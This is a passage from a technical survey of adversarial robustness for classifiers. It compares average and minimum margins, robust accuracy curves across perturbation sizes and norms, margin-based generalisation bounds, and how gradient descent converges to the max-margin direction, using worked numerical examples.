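which is useful when ε is below m̄. In the other direction, robust accuracy at ε is at most the area divided by ε, because each surviving point contributes more than ε/n to the area. These limits can be far apart. An average of 5.59 with a largest margin of 9.84 guarantees a robust accuracy of 46% at ε = 2, but the true value could be as high as 100%.

### Four training points

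Olfat and Aswani use a small data set in which the classifier with the larger average margin is sometimes better and sometimes worse. The training points (1, 2) and (10, 0) have label +1, and their negatives (−1, −2) and (−10, 0) have label −1. Neither classifier has a bias term.

The max-margin classifier has weights in the direction (1, 2). Its margins are 2.24 for the points at ±(1, 2) and 4.47 for those at ±(10, 0), with an average of 3.35. The centroid classifier has weights in the direction (11, 2), because the mean of the positive class is (5.5, 1). Its margin is smaller for the points at ±(1, 2), at 1.34, but much larger for those at ±(10, 0), at 9.84, so the average is higher, at 5.59.

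Both classifiers label every training point correctly, so each one's average margin equals the area under its robust accuracy curve. The curves cross. At ε = 2 the max-margin classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% and the centroid classifier 50%, but at ε = 5 the figures are 0% and 50%. The centroid classifier has the larger area because its robust accuracy is 50 percentage points higher over a long range of large ε and 50 points lower over a short range of smaller ε.

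Capping the margins can reverse the ranking. With τ = 2, the average capped margin is 2 for the max-margin classifier and 1.67 for the centroid classifier. The centroid classifier has the higher average only when τ exceeds 5.37, which is more than twice the max-margin classifier's smallest margin.

On new data, the comparison also depends on the point (1, −2), which is missing from the training set. In Olfat and Aswani's distribution, half the positive points are at (10, 0), a quarter at (1, 2) and a quarter at (1, −2), and the negative class is the mirror image through the origin. The max-margin classifier misclassifies (1, −2), with a margin of −1.34, while the centroid classifier gets it right, with a margin of 0.63. The table gives the robust accuracy of both classifiers on the four training points and on the full distribution.

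| Perturbation size ε | Max-margin, training | Centroid, training | Max-margin, full | Centroid, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.63 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.63 to 1.34 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.34 to 2.24 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 2.24 to 4.47 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4.47 to 9.84 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| above 9.84 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns contain the substance of Olfat and Aswani's Proposition 1. It compares an ordinary SVM with one whose objective also rewards the average score, on samples of 4k points. Both satisfy y·s(x) ≥ 1 on every training point, so the hinge loss is zero. What remains of the second objective is the squared-norm penalty minus a multiple of the average score, as in the small-norm limit, and a suitable multiple gives the centroid direction. In expected error over random samples, the SVM with the reward is better for ε below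 0.63 and between 4.47 and 9.84, worse between 1.34 and 2.24, and equal elsewhere. (A sentence near the end of the proof says that it is better everywhere below 2.24, but the error formulas just before it agree with the proposition.)

Olfat and Aswani present the result as evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and describe the range in which their method loses as very narrow. But that range is 0.89 wide, which is wider than the 0.63 range of small perturbations in which the method wins. The method also wins over a longer range of larger perturbations, but that range is less relevant. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 2) belong to opposite classes and are 2 apart, so once ε reaches 1 an attacker can move both to the same place, and no classifier can protect both. Above 4.47, the centroid classifier's whole advantage comes from the points at ±(10, 0).

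The gain also depends heavily on the sample. Half of each sample lies at ±(10, 0), and the other half consists of k pairs, each of which falls at ±(1, 2) or ±(1, −2) with equal probability. The proof uses the reward only if all k pairs fall at ±(1, 2), which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and sets it to zero for every other sample. The expected gain in ordinary accuracy is therefore a quarter of 2⁻ᵏ, or 12.5 percentage points with four training points but only 0.8 with twenty. If a sample contains both kinds of pair, the ordinary SVM already points along the first axis and classifies the whole distribution correctly. The proposition therefore concerns small samples that happen to be misleading, and it only claims that a suitable distribution exists.

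By Proposition 2, adversarial training doesn't help on this distribution. An SVM trained against perturbations up to γ, for any γ below √5 (about 2.24), has the same expected error as the ordinary SVM at every ε. The adversary lowers every margin by the same amount, so the boundary with the largest minimum margin is still the best, and training returns a longer weight vector in the same direction. This result holds if the weight penalty is weak enough for every perturbed training point to satisfy the SVM's condition.

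### Gaussian classes

For Gaussian data, the average margin and the spread of the margins determine the whole curve. Suppose that inputs with label y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, and that a linear classifier has no bias. Its margins are then Gaussian as well, with mean ŵ·μ and variance ŵᵀΣŵ, where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. The share of margins above ε is

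robust accuracy at ε = Φ((average margin − ε)/standard deviation of the margins),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below t. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) includes a proof of this formula for any linear classifier, stated as an error rate.

Since Φ(0) is one half, robust accuracy falls to 50% when ε equals the average margin. The standard deviation of the margins determines how steeply accuracy falls around that point. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, all linear classifiers have margins with the same standard deviation, so a classifier with a larger average margin is more robust at every ε.

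Unequal noise changes this. Let the class means be ±(2, 0.5), with independent noise of variance 4 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The centroid direction (2, 0.5) gives an average margin of 2.06 with a standard deviation of 1.94. The most accurate direction is Σ⁻¹μ, which is proportional to (0.01, 1) and so depends almost entirely on the less noisy second coordinate. Its average margin is 0.52, but the standard deviation is 0.10, so almost every point is on the correct side.

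Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate a theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues that gives the best robust classifier for each ε. An adversary can shift every positive input by −z and every negative input by +z, for any z of size at most ε, which moves the class means to ±(μ − z). The most damaging z minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z), the squared distance from the shifted mean to the origin relative to the noise. The best robust classifier is the ordinary best classifier for the classes shifted by this z, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z), and no non-linear classifier does better. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses the same reduction in one dimension, where each mean moves inward by ε.

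| ε | Centroid direction | Most accurate direction | Best possible | Average margin of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 81.8% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 79.0% | 57.8% | 82.9% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 70.8% | under 0.1% | 71.5% | 1.98 |

The curves for the centroid direction and the most accurate direction cross at ε ≈ 0.43, where both classifiers have a robust accuracy of about 80%. The most accurate direction is more robust to perturbations smaller than this, even though its average margin is a quarter of the centroid direction's. For larger perturbations the centroid direction is better, and its robust accuracy at ε = 1 is less than a percentage point below the best possible.

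The last column helps to explain why the average margin is only sometimes a good guide. As the attack grows, the best classifier's average margin rises towards the maximum of 2.06. At ε = 2.06 the adversary can move both class means to the origin, which makes the classes identical, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy. Maximising the average margin therefore selects the linear classifier that stays above 50% up to the largest attack size, which need not be a good classifier at the attack sizes people want protection against.

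### Curves of trained classifiers

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that the robustness curves of two classifiers can cross any finite number of times. For any two disjoint finite sets of positive perturbation sizes, they construct data on a line and two classifiers such that the first is more robust at every size in one set and the second is more robust at every size in the other.

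In the construction, the negative points lie to the left of −d and the positive points to the right of d. One classifier has its threshold at −d and the other at d. A perturbation of size up to d can move only negative points across the first threshold and only positive points across the second, so placing the two groups sets the two curves independently. The classifiers differ only in their bias, so if the classes were the same size, the two classifiers would have equal average margins, however different their curves.

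The same paper reports crossings between small convolutional networks (a standard kind of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracies, converted from the paper's robust errors, for perturbations measured in the maximum norm, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
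| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Wong and Kolter's provable defence | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for several norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at the smallest size and the worst at the largest. All three sizes are within the range researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so two papers that each reported only one size could rank the methods differently. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for a single size. They also noticed that some networks' curves bend near the size used in training, which could mean that training moved the boundary just past that distance from many points but not much further.

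These curves come from attacks, which can overestimate a margin but never underestimate it, so the true curve lies on or below the plotted one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which also plots accuracy against perturbation size, uses binary search to find the smallest size at which an attack succeeds. Certified radii are lower bounds on the margin, so curves based on them lie on or below the true curve. The area under such a curve is the average certified radius.

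*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 defended networks by attacking 1,000 images for each combination of network and norm. It recomputed the ranking of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of perturbation sizes in the Euclidean norm, and 17 of them moved at least five places as the size changed. All ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the maximum norm.

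Scionis and colleagues propose ranking networks by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size ε, which avoids having to choose a single ε. Their score divides this area by the area for an imaginary network that has, on each image, the largest margin any of the real networks achieves. The divisor is the same for all networks on a given data set and norm, so the score is proportional to the mean of the positive margins as estimated by the attacks. This ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by robust accuracy at a standard ε. In the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10, a network by Jiang and colleagues scores 73.9 and one by Cui and colleagues scores 58.3, so the first has a mean positive margin about 27% larger. At the usual benchmark size of 0.5, however, the first has a robust accuracy of 62.2% and the second 70.1%. They say that the area doesn't show whether a defence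 works better against small or large perturbations, and advise users to consider which sizes matter to them.

Some papers calculate the area under the robust accuracy curve only over a chosen range of attack sizes. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), a study of a classifier that learns from a stream of data, measures robust accuracy at seven sizes from 0.05 to 0.35 in the maximum norm and calculates the area over this range. Limiting the range avoids giving weight to implausibly large attacks, but the ranking of classifiers then depends on the limits.

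One way to choose values of ε is to use the distances between classes. Risse and colleagues measured these distances in the maximum norm and found that the closest images from different classes were 0.88 apart for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. If two such images are a distance D apart, no classifier can be robust on both once ε reaches D/2, because some image then lies within ε of each. This happens at ε = 0.44 for MNIST and 0.035 for the traffic signs, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 means something quite different on the two data sets. The closest pair only shows where conflicts begin, and most images are further from the other classes than that.

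### Different norms and the single-coordinate classifier

For a single linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. Göpfert and colleagues derive this from the distance formula, where the norm affects only the denominator, which is the same for all points. With a curved boundary, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. In their example, the boundary is a parabola, and all points are at Euclidean distance 1 from it but at various distances in the maximum norm. The Euclidean curve therefore drops all at once, while the maximum-norm curve falls in steps.

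Risse and colleagues point out that two linear classifiers generally have different stretching factors, so their robust accuracy curves can cross in one norm and not in another. For example, let the points (2, 2) and (3, 0) have label +1 and their negatives label −1. A classifier with weights (1, 0) has margins 2 and 3 in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. A second classifier, with weights (1, 1), has Euclidean margins of 2.83 and 2.12, so it is more robust than the first for ε between 2 and 2.12 and less robust between 2.83 and 3. In the maximum norm, the second classifier's margins are 2 and 1.5, so it is never more robust than the first.

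The norm also determines which classifier has the largest average margin. Let g be half the difference between the class means, and let the classes be balanced. In the maximum norm, the average margin is w·g/‖w‖₁, which can't exceed the largest |gₖ| because w·g is at most ‖w‖₁ times that value. A classifier reaches this limit by putting all its weight on the coordinate in which the class means are furthest apart. If several coordinates tie for the largest difference, it can divide the weight among them, but every other coordinate still gets zero weight.

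For the four training points above, g is (5.5, 1). In the maximum norm, the average margin is 2.5 for the max-margin direction, 4.81 for the centroid direction, and 5.5, the largest possible, for a classifier that uses only the first coordinate. If the attacker's sum of absolute changes is limited instead, the average margin is largest for a classifier whose weights are equal in size on every coordinate where the class means differ. In the Euclidean norm, it is largest for the centroid classifier. These three maximizers depend only on the difference between the class means, not on how noisy the coordinates are.

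Using only one coordinate can be the right choice. Göpfert and colleagues plot curves for a distribution from Tsipras and colleagues in which the first coordinate equals the label with probability p and minus the label otherwise. Many other coordinates carry a weak signal, with means ±η and variance 1. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a robust accuracy of p for every ε below 1. Its area is p and its error distance is 1 − p, so its average margin is 2p − 1. A classifier that averages the other coordinates can be more accurate on unperturbed inputs, but its average margin in the maximum norm is only η. A perturbation of 2η per coordinate makes it wrong on most inputs.

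Dan and colleagues give an example of the same effect in Gaussian data with unit noise in each of d coordinates. In the first of two problems, the class means are ±6 in the first coordinate and zero in all the others. In the second, the class means are ±6/√d in every coordinate. The best ordinary classifier makes about one error in a billion in both problems. Against maximum-norm perturbations of size 6/√d, the best robust accuracy is Φ(6 − 6/√d) in the first problem, which is nearly 100% when d is large, but 50% in the second. The largest possible average margins in the maximum norm are 6 in the first problem and 6/√d in the second, so in this example the problem with the larger margin is the one that allows a robust classifier.

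Average margins are less useful for choosing a classifier within one problem. Consider images of 784 pixels with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each pixel. The class means are ±0.11 in one pixel and ±0.10 in all the others. The classifier that uses only the ±0.11 pixel has the largest average margin in the maximum norm, 0.11, compared with 0.10 for a classifier that weights all pixels equally. But its margins have a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 0.011 for the equal-weight classifier. The single-pixel classifier therefore has an accuracy of 64% on unperturbed images and 58% at ε = 0.05, while the equal-weight classifier is almost always correct in both cases. The single-pixel classifier is more accurate only when ε is about 0.1 or more, where it classifies at most 51% of images correctly.

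## Statistical bounds that use the margin distribution

In statistical learning theory, training margins also give upper bounds on a classifier's error rate on new data from the same source. Each bound holds with high probability over the choice of training set, for all classifiers in a given class at once.

### The classical bound

Let K(γ) be the share of the n training points whose signed score y·s(x) is at most γ. It counts every misclassified point, and also every point that the classifier gets right by no more than γ. For a positive γ chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

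test error ≤ K(γ) + (2/γ)·C + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

This form follows from a theorem that *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) restates before extending it to attacks. C is the Rademacher complexity of the class. It is calculated by giving the training inputs random labels of +1 and −1, finding the largest average of label times score that any classifier in the class achieves, and averaging this value over all random labellings. If a class can fit random labels well, a good fit to the real labels is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new data.

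The proof replaces the error count with the ramp loss, which is 1 for negative signed scores, falls linearly to 0 at γ, and stays there. At each point, the ramp loss is at least the error count and at most the count in K(γ). Its slope has magnitude 1/γ, so a smaller γ makes the loss more sensitive to the score and increases the complexity term.

For linear classifiers with weight vectors no longer than W and inputs no longer than M, C is at most WM/√n. With W = M = 1, n = 10,000, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is 0.20 and the last term is 0.04. If 3% of the training points have signed scores of at most 0.1, the test error is at most 27% with 95% confidence. Halving γ would loosen the bound, because it would add 20 percentage points to the complexity term and reduce the share of low-scoring training points by at most 3.

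The bound is informative only if something limits the scores, because scaling up the weights of a classifier that makes no errors can reduce K(γ) to zero without moving the boundary. But W then grows by the same factor, and the complexity term cancels the gain, so only the ratio γ/W matters, and this ratio is a distance.

When the weight vector has length 1, signed scores are margins, and K(γ) is the training set's robust error (one minus its robust accuracy) at a Euclidean perturbation size of γ. The classical bound therefore uses robust error on the training data, not the average margin, to limit ordinary error on new data.

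Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first such bounds for linear classifiers in 1999. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, settled how fast the best possible bound shrinks. For unit weights, inputs no longer than 1 and γ at least 1/√n, the test error exceeds K = K(γ) by at most a constant times

√(K·ln(e/K)/(γ²n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n),

plus terms for the confidence level. If no training point has a margin below γ, the excess falls roughly as 1/(γ²n), which is faster than the 1/(γ√n) of the simpler bound. Grønlund and colleagues had already constructed data on which some linear classifier's error exceeds K(γ) by this much, up to a constant. No bound that uses only γ, K(γ) and n can therefore improve on this rate. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it gives a rate and not a usable number.

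The proof also shows why a large margin helps. It projects the inputs and the weight vector at random onto roughly 1/γ² dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor, and rounds the weights to a grid. Points with margins above γ usually stay on the correct side of the decision boundary. The classifier therefore behaves much like one from a finite list whose length does not depend on the number of input coordinates.

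### Olfat and Aswani's theorem

Olfat and Aswani derived a bound that includes the average score. Let J be the average signed score on the training set, and let c be a cap on the size of any score that a classifier in the class gives to any input. Their Theorem 1 holds for any ζ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

test error ≤ ζ(1 − J/c) + (1 − ζ)K(γ) + 4C/γ + √(ln(log₂(4c/γ))/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

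The bound holds for every γ up to c at once, which is why it needs the larger constant on C and the fourth term. Olfat and Aswani conclude that accuracy depends on a trade-off between the minimum margin and the average margin, and use this to motivate rewarding the average score in training.

The theorem does not establish a trade-off. Only the first two terms contain ζ, and they are linear in it, so for any γ the smallest value lies at ζ = 0 or ζ = 1. At ζ = 0 the bound is the classical one. Intermediate values average two upper bounds, and the result can never be lower than the better of the two. (The last term should also be multiplied by 1 + ζ, the largest value of the mixed loss in the proof, but the corrected bound is still linear.)

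Setting ζ = 1 can give a tighter bound than setting ζ = 0. Suppose that 95% of the signed scores equal c, the other 5% equal c/2, and the complexity term is 5 percentage points at γ = c. Ignoring the last two terms, the smallest bound with ζ = 0 is about 10%, which occurs when γ is just below c/2 or just below c. With ζ = 1 and γ = c, the bound is 7.5%.

But this gain only recovers what the classical bound lost by rounding. At γ = c, the ramp loss is 1 − z/c for a signed score z between 0 and c, and 1 for a negative score, so its average never exceeds 1 − J/c. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) states the classical bound with the average ramp loss in place of K(γ). That form also gives 7.5% here, and the bound based on the average score is never tighter.

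The average term is also large for most data. For linear classifiers without a bias and classes of equal size, the average margin is at most half the distance between the class means, so the average term, 1 − J/c, is at least 1 − ‖j − i‖/(2M). It can fall below one half only if the distance between the class means exceeds the length of the longest input. In Olfat and Aswani's four-point example, the average term is 44% for the centroid classifier and 67% for the max-margin classifier. The complexity term alone exceeds 100% for every permitted γ, so the theorem gives no guarantee for either classifier.

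Theorem 1 also concerns only ordinary error, without perturbations. Olfat and Aswani's case for robustness is based on their proposition about that example and on their experiments.

### Robust error on unseen data

Extending the classical bound to attacks is simple for linear classifiers and Euclidean perturbations. The attack shifts the margins of all classifiers with unit weights by the same −ε, so it adds no complexity. With C at most M/√n,

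robust test error at ε ≤ K(ε + γ) + 2M/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The relevant quantity is again one point on the training set's robust accuracy curve, now at a size slightly larger than the attack. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies attacks by paraphrase, describes two groups among the points that are not robust at this larger size. Some are already not robust to the attack on the sample, and others are robust by so little that the difference between the sample and the population could push them across the threshold.

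When the attack is measured in the maximum norm, the attacker's term ε‖w‖₁ varies between classifiers whose weights have the same Euclidean length. Yin and colleagues prove that this variation adds at most εW√d/√n to the complexity for inputs with d coordinates, and that the dependence on d is unavoidable when training limits the Euclidean length of the weights. That dependence disappears if training limits ‖w‖₁ instead. Awasthi and colleagues halve the extra term and extend the result to other norms. If training limits the p-norm of the weights and the attack is measured in the r-norm, the term grows with dimension only when 1/r + 1/p is less than 1.

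Although ε√d grows with dimension, it can be small compared with the length of the input, which already enters the ordinary bound. It is the Euclidean length of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by ε. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, this length is 2.8, while an image with brightness between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 28.

Other researchers had found that a deep network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 reached about 96% accuracy against attacks on the training images but 47% on the test images. To explain this gap, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of neural networks under maximum-norm attack also has a √d term. This makes a large gap more plausible, but it does not predict one of 49 percentage points.

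### Separated classes and the robust margin

The bounds above apply to any data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies how many examples a learner needs when some linear classifier makes no errors even under attacks of size r.

All perturbations of an input up to size r, measured in the attacker's norm, form a ball around that input. The robust margin γᵣ is the largest Euclidean distance that a separating hyperplane can keep from the balls around all possible inputs. If the attacker's norm is also Euclidean, γᵣ is the distribution's ordinary largest minimum margin minus r.

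Without an attacker, the expected error of the max-margin classifier is at most a constant times ρ²/n, where n is the number of training points and ρ is the diameter of the data divided by the largest minimum margin. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound on robust error for an algorithm that goes through the training points once. The algorithm finds the worst perturbation of each point and, if the current classifier gets the perturbed point wrong, adds the perturbed point times its label to the weight vector. The expected robust error is at most a constant times ρᵣ²/n, regardless of the number of coordinates, where ρᵣ is the diameter of the enlarged data divided by the robust margin.

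Suppose the data have a diameter of 30 and a margin of 1, and the attacker's norm is Euclidean.

| Attack size r | Enlarged diameter | Robust margin | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 0.5 | 3,844 |
| 0.9 | 31.8 | 0.1 | 101,124 |

The bound requires about four times as many examples for an attack half the size of the margin as it does for no attack, and more than a hundred times as many for an attack nine-tenths the size of the margin. When the attack is as large as the margin (r = 1), the robust margin is zero and the bound is infinite.

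Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that robust learning is difficult when a distribution has no robust margin to spare. For every learning algorithm and every n, there is a distribution, just separable at size r, on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times d/n. The max-margin classifier's ordinary error on the same distribution is of order 1/n if ρ is fixed. Many hyperplanes classify such data correctly, but only one is fully robust. Finding it requires examples near the edges of the classes, and the number required grows with the dimension.

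In the Gaussian problems that Dan and colleagues studied, the gap between robust and ordinary learning depends on the best possible robust error being larger than the best ordinary error. Here both errors are zero, and the extra difficulty of robust learning comes entirely from finding the right boundary. That difficulty depends on the points closest to the boundary, so a larger average margin would not reduce it.

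### An adversary with an average budget

The attackers considered so far could move every input by up to ε. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) instead limits the average movement over all inputs to κ. The attacker can leave points far from the boundary alone and use all the allowed movement on points near it. It may replace the data distribution with any other within a Wasserstein distance of κ. This distance is the smallest average distance that inputs must move, with their labels fixed, to turn one distribution into the other.

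The best attack is greedy. Misclassified points use none of the budget, so the attacker moves the correctly classified points to the boundary, nearest first, until the budget runs out. It may attack inputs at the last point's location only some of the time.

Suppose classifier G has a margin of 2 on each of five points, and classifier H has margins of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 4 and 9. H has the larger average margin, 3 against 2. With κ = 0.4, the attacker can move the points a total distance of 5 × 0.4 = 2. That is enough to move one point to G's decision boundary, but three points to H's, since 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.

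| Average budget κ | Worst-case error of G | Worst-case error of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

H is safer only when κ exceeds 1.71, and at that point the attacker can make either classifier misclassify about 86% of inputs.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright express the worst-case error in terms of the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance. At level ρ, it is the average distance over the fraction ρ of points with the smallest distances, with misclassified points counted as zero. The worst-case error is at most ρ exactly when ρ times this average is at least κ. For H, the lowest 60% of the distances average 0.67, and 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4, which matches the table.

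At ρ = 1 the conditional value-at-risk is the mean of all the distances, so for a classifier without errors, the average margin is exactly the budget at which the attacker can make every input wrong. This budget is 2 for G and 3 for H, but few users would care which classifier needs more to fail on every input. At smaller budgets, the worst-case error depends on the lower tail of the margin distribution. As long as κ is no more than 1/n times the smallest positive margin, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus κ divided by that margin.

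The best classifier changes with the budget κ in the same way. For small enough κ, the best of the classifiers with the fewest errors is the one with the largest margin on correctly classified points. Ho-Nguyen and Wright guarantee this on n equally weighted points only when κ is below 1/n of that margin, which is a tiny budget for a large data set. For larger budgets, the best classifier maximises the conditional value-at-risk at a level equal to its own worst-case error.

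If the distribution of new data lies within κ of the training sample, the same worst-case error also bounds the ordinary test error. This bound is hard to use with images because a sample in many dimensions usually lies far from the distribution that produced it.

### Bounds for networks and their numerical values

For a neural network, the complexity term has to account for every layer. A 2017 bound by Bartlett and colleagues, which Yin and colleagues restate, contains the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector.

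This bound is loose even in the simplest case, a linear classifier with unit weights, which is a one-layer network. For this classifier, the network bound on C is about 26·ln(n)·ln(2d) times the linear bound M/√n, a factor of about 2,100 for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. If the images have length 10 and γ is 5, the complexity term falls below 100% only with more than 200 million images.

Researchers still use such bounds to motivate training methods. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses a loss term that enforces a minimum logit margin on training images, and cites the 2017 bound to argue that this term tightens it. The term does so only if the weights don't grow to match, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles both every logit margin and the product of spectral norms.

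Much of the recent work on robust error uses PAC-Bayes analysis, which bounds the error of randomly perturbed copies of the network by comparing the trained weights with a distribution over weights fixed before training. Margins connect this bound to the original network, because a point that the network classifies correctly by γ stays correct if a perturbation of the weights changes the scores by much less than γ. For robust error, the same must hold for the smallest logit margin within the attacker's reach. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies this analysis to networks that classify graphs, and *S2O* (2026) uses a robust margin loss of this kind to support a form of adversarial training. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) relates generalisation to the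 certified radius and the weights, and derives a penalty on spectral norms from the result.

These theorems identify quantities that training might control, but such bounds have predicted actual error rates poorly. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) describes bounds for deep networks as historically so pessimistic that they might guarantee an error below 200%. Bounds above 100% are called vacuous because they hold for any classifier. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that bounds based on margins or spectral norms become vacuous for networks of the size used on CIFAR-10. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) still describes bounds that hold for a whole class of models at once as often vacuous for networks with many more parameters than they need. All three papers discuss ordinary error. Robust error is usually higher, which leaves a narrower range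 for informative bounds. For the CIFAR-10 network above, a valid bound had to lie between 53% and 100% to be informative.

However, PAC-Bayes methods have produced non-vacuous bounds on ordinary error for some networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Mustafa and colleagues that, according to its title, gives non-vacuous bounds on adversarial error for stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random.

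Held-out data give a much tighter estimate. If a verifier determines whether the network is robust at size ε on each of 10,000 test images not used in training, then with 95% confidence the true robust error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. This calculation does not use γ or a complexity term. If the developer uses attacks instead of a verifier, the measured error may be too low.

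## Which margins gradient descent enlarges

Gradient descent on an unpenalised logistic loss favours some decision boundaries over others that fit the training data equally well, even though the loss contains no term for distance from the boundary. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, which is unrelated to the bias term b. A linear classifier that starts from zero weights first moves in the direction with the largest average margin. On separable data, it converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, whose average margin can be much smaller.

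### The first step and the later ones

At zero weights every score is zero, so the logistic loss has the same slope, −½, at every training point. The gradient of the average loss is therefore −½ times the mean of yᵢxᵢ, and a first step of size η gives

w = (η/2)·(mean of yᵢxᵢ) = (η/2)(p₊j − p₋i).

When the classes are balanced, the first step of the weights is (η/4)(j − i), which points along the centroid direction for any step size. The first step of the bias, (η/2)(p₊ − p₋), is then zero. If the classifier has no bias term, the average margin is ŵ·(mean of yᵢxᵢ), so the direction of the first step maximises it even when the classes are unbalanced.

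From the second step on, points with low scores have more influence. With Olfat and Aswani's four training points, at ±(1, 2) and ±(10, 0), a first step of size 0.1 gives the weights (0.275, 0.05), so (1, 2) has a score of 0.375 and (10, 0) a score of 2.75. The slope of the loss at (1, 2) is now nearly seven times the slope at (10, 0), so the weights start to turn towards (1, 2).

The table shows how this classifier changes during training in the limit of very small steps. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so reaching a time of 1,000 with a step size of 0.01 takes 100,000 steps.

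| Training time | Minimum margin | Average margin | Angle from the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.34 | 5.59 | 53° |
| 1 | 1.97 | 5.06 | 28° |
| 10 | 2.18 | 4.23 | 12° |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 3.74 | 5° |
| 1,000,000 | 2.23 | 3.56 | 3° |
| Limit | 2.24 | 3.35 | 0° |

The minimum margin rises while the average falls, as Wu and Yu observed on handwritten digits. Whether longer training improves robust accuracy depends on the attack size ε. On these four points, robust accuracy at ε = 2 rises from 50% to 100% soon after time 1. At ε = 5, it falls from 50% to zero somewhere between times 1,000 and 1,000,000, when the margins of the points at ±(10, 0) drop below 5.

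### Convergence to the max-margin direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this limit is general. Their theorem covers linear classifiers without a bias term, separable data, any starting point and any sufficiently small constant step size. The loss must be smooth and decreasing, with a slope that shrinks exponentially for large scores, as the logistic loss does. After t steps the weights are

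w(t) = ŵ_max·ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ_max is the shortest vector that gives every training point a signed score of at least 1, and so points in the max-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and never grows faster than ln ln t, so the first term eventually determines the direction.

The proof depends on how the gradient weights the points. With the exponential loss e^(−z), a point with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−‖w‖m). If two points have margins of 1 and 2, the first has 2.7 times the influence of the second when ‖w‖ = 1, and about 22,000 times when ‖w‖ = 10. When the data are separable, the loss can keep falling as long as the weights grow, so ‖w‖ increases without limit. Eventually only the points with the smallest margins contribute appreciably to the gradient, and the weight vector becomes a positive combination of them,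 which is the condition that characterises the solution of a support vector machine.

The direction of w(t) converges slowly, because a fixed remainder has to become small relative to ln t, where t is now the training time. In the four-point example, w(t) is close to (0.2, 0.4)·ln t + (0.47, 0.23). Squaring t doubles ln t, which roughly halves the angle between w(t) and its limiting direction. The loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t, and can be tiny while the boundary is still turning.

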